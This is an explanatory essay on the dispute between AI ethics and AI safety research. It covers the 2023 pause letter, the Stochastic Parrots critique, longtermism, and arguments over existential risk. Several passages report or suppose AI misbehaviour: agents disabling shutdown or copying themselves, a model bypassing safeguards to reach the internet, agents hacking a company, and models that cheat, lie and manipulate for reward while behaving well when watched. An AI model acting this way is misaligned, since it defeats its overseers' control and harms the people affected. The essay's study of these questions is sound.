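# AI ethics and existential risk: whether to treat them together, who decides, what limits apply, and whether to pause

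## Two fields and the dispute between them

AI ethics is research and advocacy on the harms and injustices of AI systems in use, such as bias, exploited labour, surveillance and concentrated power. AI safety is research on keeping capable AI systems reliable and under human control. Both began to take their present form in the mid-2010s, as organisations started adopting AI systems. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces their roots further back, to technology ethics, the social study of science and the engineering of safe machinery. People in both fields think that companies develop AI with too few checks, but they disagree, at times bitterly, about which dangers to prioritise.

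Biased hiring software is a typical concern of AI ethics. Suppose a company trains software to rank job applicants, using the records of everyone it hired over ten years. If its managers favoured men, the records will reflect that preference, and the software may learn to mark down details that suggest an applicant is a woman, such as a women's college on the CV, even if nobody enters the applicant's sex. Rejected applicants rarely learn why they failed and have nobody to appeal to. A researcher in AI ethics will ask who built the system, who chose to use it, and what the company owes the people it turned away.

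The standard worry in AI safety concerns agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own, for instance by writing and running code. An agent cannot complete its task if its operators switch it off first, so if training has rewarded only completion, a capable agent may disable the switch or copy itself to another machine. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so an agent could do this without malice or fear of death. Researchers study how to train agents that accept correction and how to detect those that do not. The worst outcome is a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests.

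Loss of control is one possible route to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Much of the early argument about existential risk concerned superintelligence, or AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to two writers on superintelligence, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom held that superintelligence could turn out so well or so badly that people must work out how to make it safe before building it. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these fears into an engineering agenda. Its five problems included harmful side effects, "reward hacking" (a system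 earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) and the supervision of systems whose work people cannot fully check. Its first author, Dario Amodei, now heads the AI company Anthropic.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the overriding one. It gives an obvious reason to care about extinction, which would prevent all later generations from existing. But someone who gives future people no weight can still fear extinction because it would kill everyone now alive, and much AI safety work, such as research on systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, does not depend on concern about extinction. Critics have called the AI safety field ideologically uniform because of its ties to longtermism and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. The charge has some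 basis in the field's history. However, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists the belief that AI safety researchers are uniformly strong longtermists among the oversimplifications that persist when the two fields do not talk to each other, along with the belief that AI ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

### Why "near-term against long-term" is a poor label

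Many writers have distinguished the two fields by whether they focus on near-term or long-term AI. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentist" and "futurist". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described two seemingly separate communities, one concerned with privacy and algorithmic bias and the other with superhuman AI, and argued that it was a mistake to think their concerns were unconnected.

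The labels "near-term" and "long-term" contribute to the dispute. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that authors who use them conflate four separate things: whether the AI systems exist now or would be much more advanced, whether their effects on society are immediate or distant, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and they do not always vary together. A biased hiring system is current technology, but if it keeps a group out of a profession for a generation, its effects may last very long and be hard to reverse. Concerns about control now also apply to existing systems. In 2026, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, an internal OpenAI model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

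Talk of two camps also leads people to answer arguments that their opponents never made. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who argued from a survey that superhuman AI was not a threat, since few experts expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important it was to work on the problem already, and whether such work could achieve anything. Some of these disagreements are moral, such as whether we owe more to people alive today than to those who will live later, or whether the worst off should have priority. Others are factual, mainly how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that do not exist yet.

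The two fields also differ in what they count as evidence. AI ethics researchers have tended to start from harms that have already occurred, and they have a stronger tradition of conducting interviews and working alongside affected communities. AI safety researchers mostly try to anticipate harms. They measure what models can do, attack them to find weaknesses, and reason about what more capable models might do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed a safety community that works through online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and that relies heavily on trust and reputation.

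Part of this contrast may be a difference between academic disciplines. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17. They grouped the researchers by type of work (technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative) rather than by allegiance to ethics or safety. Respondents broadly agreed that research with human subjects is valuable, but technical researchers tended to value it less and worked across disciplines less often. An engineer who studies fairness may therefore agree more about evidence with an engineer who studies control than with a sociologist who studies fairness. The sample came mainly from one conference that draws people from both fields, so it probably contains few people who want nothing to do with the other side.

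The two fields also differ over responsibility. According to Roytburg and Miller, AI safety often diagnoses a failure as a wrongly specified objective, whereas AI ethics treats it as the product of institutions and technology that together perpetuate and worsen past inequities. A safety inquiry therefore leads to the training process, and an ethics inquiry to the people who built, sold and used the system. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that AI ethics researchers mainly see governance as a way to assign liability and keep developers accountable, while AI safety researchers are more concerned with making systems technically robust throughout their life. This is a difference of emphasis, since safety researchers also blame competition between developers for lowering standards of caution.

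Each field proposes remedies that fit its view of the problem. In the same body of papers, participatory methods (bringing affected people into design and decisions) and demands for institutional transparency appeared almost only on the ethics side. Attempts to read a model's internal mechanisms, make it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, or monitor its written reasoning for misbehaviour were on the safety side. Each side doubts the other's tools. Engineers complain that a call for justice does not tell them what to change in a model, and critics of AI safety reply that a good score on a technical test can be treated as settling moral questions that nobody has answered.

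The two fields also overlap, since both deal with opaque decisions, misleading benchmarks and weak governance. Yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. They used a language model for the first sorting and checked 272 of the papers by hand. The exact percentage depends on where they drew the line between a passing mention and real engagement, but engagement would be uncommon under any plausible definition.

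### The pause letter of 2023

The dispute predates the current generation of AI. By 2016 Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, had called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", a remark that Baum (2016) quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The dispute reached a much wider public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023).

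The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, so that systems built under them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also called on policymakers to adopt measures including new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, and liability for harm.

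The letter's reasons came from both fields. It asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away all jobs, and then whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them and risk losing control of civilisation. The call was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that systems already on the market could stay in use and that very few developers could train models of the size in question. The letter had not defined "more powerful than GPT-4", and the FAQs suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a measure. They also conceded that the proposed governance measures would take longer than six months, so the pause was partly a way to gather political will.

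Staff of the Institute wrote the text in consultation with experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award for computing, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI. Both signed, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and several research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The heads of DeepMind and OpenAI are not among the prominent names. The letter is dated 22 March. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565. Some early entries were false because the text leaked before the Institute was ready to verify names.

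*Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of large language models, is the first work the letter cites, but its authors rejected the letter in a statement that the DAIR Institute (2023) published on 31 March. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little and wanted an indefinite halt. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, denied that it was neglecting present harms and described these and future risks as "not mutually exclusive challenges".

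No general pause followed. Two months later Altman did sign a statement on extinction, with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the statement, a single sentence, placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It contained no request to stop anything. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote on behalf of the Institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He also pointed to new government activity: an executive order in the United States on sharing safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to judge how much of this the letter brought about, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the letter.

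### Three senses of joint treatment

People who propose treating the concerns of AI ethics and AI safety together can mean quite different things, and much of the argument about their proposals depends on which they mean.

Shared research means people from both fields work on the same problem. A good candidate is whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim, since a test of bias and a test of dangerous capability can be invalid for the same reason. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defend joint work on such problems but deliberately leave open whether the two communities or their moral outlooks could or should be brought together.

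Sharing a policy means supporting the same rule, possibly for different reasons. *Bridging the gap*, an article on AI policy, argues for an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from legal theory for when people agree on a particular measure without agreeing on the principles behind it. An advocate of workers' rights and a researcher worried about loss of control can both support independent audits. Even the pause letter's critics from the *Stochastic Parrots* team agreed with its request for watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021.

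A single ranking of priorities is a much stronger demand. It means putting present harms and existential risk on one scale and allocating money, talent and political attention by the resulting order. This requires deciding how a small or disputed probability of extinction compares with certain injury to people now living, which brings back every moral and factual disagreement that shared research and shared policy allow people to set aside. A person can therefore consistently favour shared research and shared policy but reject a single ranking. Someone else may accept a single ranking, conclude that one concern far outweighs the other, and see little reason for joint work.

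In 2023 outsiders asked the leading AI companies to slow down, and by late 2026 the heads of those companies were asking for slower development themselves. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace in September. On 30 November, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei urged giving the US government the power to halt advanced development temporarily. Legislators who take up such requests have to decide which harms a slowdown should prevent, and AI ethics and AI safety still give them different advice on that question.

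## The case for putting present harms first

Researchers who want to put present harms first give several independent arguments. They argue that AI systems already harm identifiable people, and that talk of autonomous machines hides the responsibility of the companies that build and deploy these systems. They also argue that predictions of doom make products sound more powerful than they are, and that the people making them often profit from them. Finally, they argue that longtermism leads its followers to neglect living people for the sake of people who may never exist. Some of these arguments are good reasons to adopt a particular policy but poor reasons to think extinction is unlikely, so each needs to be assessed separately.

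### The *Stochastic Parrots* statement

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made most of these arguments in March 2023, when they answered the pause letter. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. In their DAIR statement they listed three ongoing harms that they said the letter failed to address:

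1. the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" to create products that profit a handful of entities;
2. an explosion of synthetic media, which reproduces systems of oppression and endangers the information people rely on;
3. the concentration of power in a few hands, which worsens social inequities.

The letter included a concern about propaganda and a request for watermarks, so the charge that it addressed none of this was too strong. But it contained nothing to help the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the outputs of generative systems, or the artists whose work companies took for profit. The pause also would not have removed any system already causing the three harms.

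The four authors wanted regulation centred on transparency. They argued that people should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media, and that organisations building generative systems should have to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. Companies should be responsible for making their tools safe and accountable for what those tools produce. The authors also wanted regulators to prevent exploitative labour practices, and the people most affected to have a say. They rejected the letter's suggestion that society must adapt to whatever AI brings. They saw the race to build larger models as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which regulation could change.

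### Certain harms and forecast harms

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) collects examples of harm that require no forecasting. In a preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. A US federal court fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented. In cases like these, an investigator can establish what happened and who suffered, and later check whether a remedy worked, which nobody can do with extinction. The paper quotes Yudkowsky's admission that there are no actuarial statistics for calculating the annual probability of an AI catastrophe.

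They also cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 69% said AI tools could lead to more reliance on pattern recognition without understanding and 58% said results could entrench bias. However, the poll was about the use of AI in science, so it is weak evidence of how likely those scientists thought extinction was.

Certainty matters more if attention is scarce. In the 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics cannot study every danger at once. They compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God however improbable God is. An infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, which leaves no room for further argument. They do not want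 research on existential risk to stop, but they deny that extinction by superintelligent AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

The comparison with Pascal works against people who rely on a tiny probability, but many who warn about AI think the probability is large. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Both may be badly wrong, but a critic has to show that their estimate is too high, which the objection to infinite losses does not do.

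Richards and colleagues base their low estimate of extinction risk on AI systems' dependence on people for electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligence would need people until someone had automated mining, shipping, chip-making and the rest of the supply chain, and each step toward that automation would give people a chance to stop. On this view, society can work on present harms now and turn to extinction risk if those steps begin.

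Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, think that most of these checkpoints come too late. They wrote out three arguments from newspapers and blogs as numbered premises and examined each premise. A superintelligence, they reply, would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off. They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build such a system, but that checkpoint works only if developers recognise what they are about to build and agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the pause of 2023. Their reply gives the superintelligence its powers by definition, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that such a system can exist.

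Critics could fairly call loss of control hypothetical in 2023, but that is harder now. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Dario Amodei gave this incident as one of his reasons for wanting a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. In *From AI race to AI brakes*, Sharma (2026) describes how Amodei explained his change of mind: he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. The incidents of 2026 are a long way from extinction, and how far AI could go from one to the other is still a matter of forecasting. But such failures now clearly occur, and the dispute is about how far they could grow.

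### Who is responsible for what a machine does

Gebru, Bender and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors object to describing software as a mind because such language shifts blame from the builders to the software. They wrote in their statement for DAIR, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." Gebru and Bender applied this to the summer's hacking incidents in *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (the Turkish translation of an article they wrote for *MIT Technology Review* in September 2026). They reported that cybersecurity experts saw the incidents more as negligence by OpenAI, which had not put basic, well-established security practices in place, than as a model out of control. Gebru and Bender argue that the term "runaway models" assigns the company's responsibility to its product.

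They are right about responsibility, but the danger may still be real. If a laboratory neglects its seals and a pathogen escapes, the laboratory is to blame, but the pathogen still spreads. The charge of negligence also partly supports the other side's case. Poor containment matters because the software inside may do things its operators did not intend.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a more ambitious version, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. Its premises are that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as recklessness, malice or poor foresight, and that people have good reason to reduce those failings anyway. Reducing them also reduces the existential risk, so the conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

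Swoboda and colleagues accept that dealing with familiar human weaknesses would reduce many serious risks, but they reject the conclusion because someone may need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which weaknesses matter most. They also doubt that every such risk depends on human failings. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly, yet their results could be dangerous when others combine them. If a defender counts the careless combination as another human failing, then every harm from any technology comes from human failing, and the premise is no longer useful for deciding what to do.

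Accountability also works differently for present harms and extinction. A rejected job applicant can sue the company that built the hiring software, and that prospect gives the company a reason to take care. Nobody can sue after an extinction, so anyone who gives that outcome some weight has to rely on duties that apply before a system runs. Some of the disclosure rules in the 2023 statement are duties of this kind, although they were proposed for other reasons.

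### Hype and profit

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the argument about hype in their book *The AI Con* (2025). According to *IA, la grande escroquerie* (Guillaud, 2025), a long review of the book, they regard "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term and think that technology hype serves to sell products. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or imminent. The book distinguishes "boosters", who promise that AI will transform the world for the better, from "doomers", who fear that it will destroy the world. The design magazine Eye summarises the book as arguing that doomers merely add to the hype, because they also exaggerate the AI industry's importance, and that they ignore what the industry is already doing to people and the planet.

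Bender and Hanna hold that AI does not work as advertised and that it also threatens people's livelihoods. These claims are consistent because an employer does not need software that matches a skilled worker, only software that is cheap and somebody in charge who believes the sales pitch. According to Guillaud, the hype hides how companies replace good services with facsimiles, turn stable careers into piecework and devalue social services. This harm occurs because the technology is worse than people think, so people who debate AI on the assumption that it will keep getting more powerful will tend to miss it.

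Hype is a weaker argument against existential risk, though. Gebru and Bender describe how OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved mathematical problems open for at least ten years. Mathematicians who were astonished at first later found the results less novel than they had seemed, and some accused the company of plagiarism. If the mathematicians are right, OpenAI deserves less trust. But software can break into a computer network without producing anything original, and outsiders can test directly whether it can break in.

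Hype is also part of what Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument. In this argument, talk of existential risk has four effects: it raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT's success is the simpler explanation, since it brought in investors and also made people worry about faster development. They did not test this explanation against the alternative, and they grant that some trade-offs between the two kinds of risk may exist.

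The suspicion about money has a firmer basis. Jecker and colleagues use a standard definition of a conflict of interest, a situation in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. AI companies profit from AI, so a society that relies on them for ethical guidance creates such a conflict. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, both companies were preparing what could be record stock-market offerings, although OpenAI said it would hold off for the year, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. People outside AI ethics doubted them too. The Indian Express names the investor David Sacks among those who questioned the motives of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei.

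A self-interested warning can still be true. Companies in other industries have usually played down the dangers of their products, as Swoboda and colleagues observe of tobacco and energy firms. A company that tells the public its product might kill everyone is inviting regulation, though it might still gain if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Others who give the same warning have no such motive. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Jacob Coxon, whose warnings set off the debate of September 2026, had just resigned from Anthropic.

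Both sides have conflicts of interest. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found 84 documents of AI ethics guidance, most of them from the technology industry and none from Africa or South America. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay against prioritising extinction, is a vice president at Google. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the reply to that essay, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. These conflicts don't refute what they wrote, but a conflict of interest does justify having independent people check a company's claims and keeping the company from writing its own rules.

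The critics held their position after the September calls. Prospect reports that Bender complained about how expertise was "being constructed in this news cycle". The magazine itself argued that journalists believed industry insiders too readily and dismissed critics as sceptics. In November, Duran (2026) introduced his interview with Gebru, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, by asking whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Later that month, the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, accused leading Democrats of courting "AI safety" grifters.

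### Longtermism and the living

The 2023 statement calls longtermism a dangerous ideology. It associates the Future of Life Institute with a vision in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans", colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for the views they see behind this vision: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. In their 2026 article, Gebru and Bender say that claims of an imminent and dangerous superintelligence have no basis in sound science or engineering. They trace these claims to transhumanism, to wishes about the digital people of an imagined future, and to eugenics, the old programme of trying to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

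Jecker and colleagues argue that theories that tell people to maximise total good can justify sacrificing the rights of people alive today for a distant goal. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that longtermism would move resources away from problems such as global poverty. He asks readers to imagine living every human life, past and future, and to consider what they would then want people to do now. Jecker and colleagues doubt that a movement made up largely of young, white, university-educated men in North America and Europe can speak for all of humanity. They contrast longtermism with the African ethic of ubuntu, which allows people some partiality toward those they already have ties to. They add that this tradition often treats past, present and future generations as one community, so a person can care about descendants without adding up their welfare.

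They also argue that people who never exist because AI has destroyed humanity are not wronged. Even if that is correct, it does not cover people who are alive when the catastrophe happens. A 1% chance that everyone now living will die amounts to about eighty million expected deaths, without counting future generations. The critique of longtermism does have force in ranking priorities. Counting trillions of possible digital people makes a minute reduction in the risk of extinction preferable to almost any help for the living, but only for those who accept that way of counting.

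People can arrive at a true belief for bad reasons, so the ideology of those who predict a catastrophe does not determine how probable it is. To show that their belief is false, a critic needs evidence about AI systems and the people who control them, which the history of transhumanism does not provide.

Jecker and colleagues also argue that it is inconsistent to halt AI development over existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or antibiotic-resistant bacteria. A halt could also delay benefits such as new antibiotics, two of which, halicin and abaucin, researchers found with the help of AI. The charge of inconsistency depends on the other dangers being at least as likely as AI to threaten humanity's existence, which Jecker and colleagues call plausible but do not try to show. Governments could also resolve the inconsistency by doing more about nuclear weapons.

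### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the focus on superintelligence for reasons that have little to do with ideology or motive. They intend the title of *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They oppose treating AI as something like a separate species, a habit common among both optimists and pessimists.

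Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will soon cause mass unemployment, because an invention goes through several stages before it changes the economy. First, somebody develops a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as code editors. A few people adopt the products early, and organisations rearrange their work around them only later. Each stage can limit the speed of change, so even very rapid progress in the laboratory changes the economy slowly.

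Slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new tool the day it appears. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in a 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say the risk from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can cope with the attacks that succeed. They favour building resilience by paying people to find and report software flaws, helping hospitals and schools defend their networks, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Tools that find software vulnerabilities far better than any unaided human have been freely available for years, and defenders have adopted them.

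Kapoor and Narayanan require strong justification for what they call extraordinary interventions. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and openly released models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, governments would therefore need ever more control over what people may build and publish. Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose regulation as such. According to a Jotwell review of the original essay, their argument is aimed at aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and leaves room for laws on deepfakes,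 misinformation and lost jobs.

This is a better argument for putting present harms first than the appeal to hype, because it allows that AI may be very powerful. Its clear weak point is the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that this loop will begin within two to ten years, and that calculations based on what AI cannot do will then be moot. The loop could run inside a single company, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change how they work. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories are well placed to know, but they also have an interest in the industry's success. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case stands if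 the signatories are wrong, but if they are right, the history of electricity is a poor guide to what comes next, and resilience would have to develop much faster than governments usually manage. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming.

### Dissent within AI ethics

Some scholars accept much of this criticism without dismissing existential risk. Jecker and colleagues object to longtermism but conclude that people should take existential risk seriously alongside other urgent ethical concerns. They advise asking who bears the risk and whose knowledge counts, and not assuming that longtermism is the best response. Their complaint that a narrow group leads the discussion is a reason to bring more people into it. Carina Prunkl, who criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term" in earlier work with Jess Whittlestone, is one of Swoboda's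 co-authors. Their paper finds that none of the three popular arguments gives a compelling reason to set existential risk aside.

Concern for justice can also lead to this view. The poor would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and they have had almost no influence over whether companies take that risk. Laura Weidinger, known for her research on the ethical and social risks of language models, wrote in support of *Pacing the Frontier* without mentioning superintelligence or future generations. She argued that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be intentional about how they introduce it, and that a "mindless race" without assurances on governance, safety or the public interest hinders this. Narayanan and Kapoor also use electricity as their example of a normal technology.

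## The case for putting existential risk first

Some researchers, and a few of the people who build AI, rank existential risk above the harms that AI already does. Their argument usually has four premises:

1. Companies may soon build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. Nobody knows how to ensure that such systems stay under human control.
3. A failure of control could be irreversible.
4. An irreversible loss of everything outweighs harms that people can recover from, even if its probability is modest.

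The argument works even if everything AI ethics researchers say about exploited workers and careless companies is correct, so a critic has to dispute one of its premises.

Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that humanity could lose so much that even a small reduction in existential risk is extremely valuable. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's power to destroy itself has outgrown its wisdom. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with AI as the largest single contributor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title states its argument, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Anyone who accepts that argument has little need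 for one based on modest probabilities.

In May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on extinction meant to attract broad support. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed that format because more people could agree on one sentence than on a long letter. More than 100 professors of AI signed. Signing did not commit them to any probability, date or mechanism, or to ranking extinction above present harms. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, named systemic bias and misinformation among the urgent risks and said that societies can manage several risks at once.

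### Systems more capable than people

The main reason to expect such systems soon is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported large gains within a year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to accelerate AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a method for training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster gains within a year or two. In the lectures collected as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says this could soon mean billions of agents better than the best humans at almost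 everything. Both men's ties to OpenAI give them a conflict of interest.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the argument for existential risk from AI depends on a poor idea of intelligence. He says intelligence is not a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, quotes this view in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and that the series will pass people at some point. His reply assumes that the trend continues, which is part of what Pinker doubts. But Pinker's point about mechanisms doesn't show that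 AI will stay below human ability. A system could be uneven and still beat people at planning, persuasion and programming, the skills the argument needs. The need for experiments is a better objection, because it limits how fast even a brilliant system could learn.

Other sceptics accept that machines could surpass people but doubt that current designs will get there. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who founded AMI Labs, has argued for years that a system trained mainly on text has no adequate model of the physical world and cannot plan in it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long complained that neural networks do well on problems like those in their training data but fail on unfamiliar ones. The agents of 2026 carry out long, multi-step tasks, so the strongest claims about what language models could never do now look wrong. The systems might still stop improving before they surpass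 people generally. But this is mostly a dispute about how and when machines could surpass people. LeCun wants to build a better architecture, and if he succeeds, people will need a way to control it.

Priorities depend on when superintelligence might arrive, though. If it is fifty years away, there is a reasonable case for dealing with present harms now and leaving most of the work on control to people who will know what the machines are like.

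### Keeping control

Developers create a neural network by adjusting a vast number of settings until it scores well in training, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and then they test the result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who like sex and sweet food, and who later invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. A company that rewards helpful answers may likewise produce a system that pursues something merely correlated with helpfulness, and nobody would notice until the system had new options. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die "as a side effect".

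Christiano thinks the problem is already visible on a small scale. He says present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means getting AI systems to act on human intentions), wrote that researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one. Human supervision is also declining. In NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, described a researcher at a leading laboratory who said that people there no longer checked AI-generated work themselves and had set another AI system to monitor the first.

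The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately choose the training data, examine the system and start again after a bad result. It is also somewhat reassuring that most chatbots do roughly what their users want most of the time. But a system that pursued only a high score would also behave well while people were watching, so the evidence of cheating is very important.

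A lack of guarantees does not show that failure is likely. People use plenty of machines that nobody has proved safe. Hubinger himself says the risk from current models is low. According to Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'*, he worries about a superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, and no experiment on today's models can settle how such a system would behave.

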